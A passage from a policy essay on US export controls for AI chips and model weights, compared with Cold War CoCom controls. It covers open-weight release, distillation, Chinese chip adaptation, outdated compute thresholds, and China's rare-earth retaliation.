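Removing the licence requirement for exporting model weights probably matters less than it seems, because companies that keep their weights secret do so for commercial reasons and have little wish to export them. Theft is the greater danger, and a licence requirement would not stop it.

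### Open release and distillation

The control on weights left out open-weight models because any government or company in the world can download a model once its developer publishes it, and neither the developer nor a licence requirement can take it back.

Anyone can copy a published AI model without limit, so a single developer outside a coalition can supply everyone. The nearest problem CoCom faced was foreign availability, where buyers could get comparable goods from non-member countries, but manufacturers there could make only a limited quantity. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, and no allied agreement will stop Chinese companies from publishing them.

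Open release undermines some aims of control more than others. A single release by a capable developer is enough to defeat an allied effort to keep dangerous abilities from everyone. If the allies only want to keep China behind the best American models, a Chinese release gives China nothing new, but an American release would help it catch up. What American companies choose to publish therefore matters more to that aim than any export rule.

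Distillation can pass on abilities even when the weights stay secret. A developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill in the areas the questions cover. Because a language model's output is good training material, an imitator can learn more from observing it than from dismantling a chip.

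Export law does little to restrict remote use of AI models. Wiley notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has historically not treated it as an export when a foreign customer uses software on an American server without being able to download it. The company that runs the model therefore has to police its use by checking who its customers are and watching for unusual activity. This is difficult because a developer collecting training material from the model can look much like any other heavy user.

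Distillation also has limits. The imitator still needs chips for its own training, and it has to wait until a stronger model exists, so distillation is better suited to following closely than to taking the lead.

### Whether the controls widened the gap

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, or 7 percent of that of the American data centre Colossus 2.

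Chinese models seem much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. A commentary from King's College London still puts the United States ahead in foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other products run on, but describes China as moving quickly. Chinese models are also popular with OpenRouter's users, but China's six leading AI companies take in only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

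Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of AI chips. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that the shortage will get worse as Chinese demand grows, and that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. McGuire and Epoch AI both put Huawei far behind Nvidia, but their figures are hard to reconcile. McGuire claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, while by Epoch AI's figures, 13 times Huawei's 2026 output would equal half of Nvidia's for the same year.

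Critiques such as the Lawfare article focus instead on Chinese models. Chinese developers may have made up for part of the chip shortage with efficient software, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation. But their models seem unlikely to have been worse if they had been free to buy any chips they wanted.

The evidence that the controls redirected Chinese effort is stronger. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. It has also designed around its shortages. One of this year's chips apparently uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity, and handles the part of the work that slower memory affects least. Huawei also compensates for its weaker individual chips by linking 384 of them into a single system, while Nvidia's comparable system has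 72.

Software developers are also adapting. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have started to run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

American policy only partly caused this. The Chinese government set out in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own ban on the chip in 2025. The American controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to do what their government already wanted.

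### Private firms, civilian buyers and slow lists

Private companies decide much of what happens in AI. King's College London puts American private investment at about 12 times China's, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Governments depend on companies like these even for basic facts, such as how many of the companies' chips Chinese customers rent.

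Private firms also made the computers that occupied much of CoCom's time, and most of their customers were civilians. But armed forces and online shops now want the same chips. The November rule is meant to distinguish between them by how the chips are used. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products and posts that people see online. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but a data centre that ranks shopping results one month could train a language model the next. Someone will have to check how exempt data centres use their chips, as company staff were meant to do with computers at the Kama River truck plant.

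The speed of change is a more serious problem. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years, roughly the interval between CoCom's list reviews in the early 1970s. Fixed thresholds can therefore go out of date quickly. The control on weights used a threshold of 10^26 calculations, meant for the most advanced models of January 2025. Colossus 2 could perform that many in about 13 hours at its theoretical top speed. Real training is slower, but the threshold would soon have caught many ordinary models.

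CoCom also had trouble keeping its limits on personal computers current, and it could not change its list without every member's consent. The United States can now revise its chip rules alone, and has done so almost every year since 2022. This keeps the limits more current, but allies and companies have to catch up each time.

### Trade with China and retaliation

The Soviet Union had little that CoCom's members needed. China is the largest trading partner of several chip-making allies, and it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in motors, electronics and weapons.

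China has used that position. On 30 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. China announced broad controls on rare earths the following month. The two governments then agreed to a truce and suspended their new rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the American suspension until 10 January 2027. Chinese pressure therefore helped to suspend a measure against one of the most common ways around the controls.

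China also denounced a move by lawmakers in July 2026 to put three of the bills now before Congress into the defence package, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Retaliation has some precedent, since China seems to have used coal and iron ore to press Japan in the 1950s. The threat is greater now because China sells much more of what the allies need and can target the most vulnerable countries. But cutting off trade would also hurt China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.
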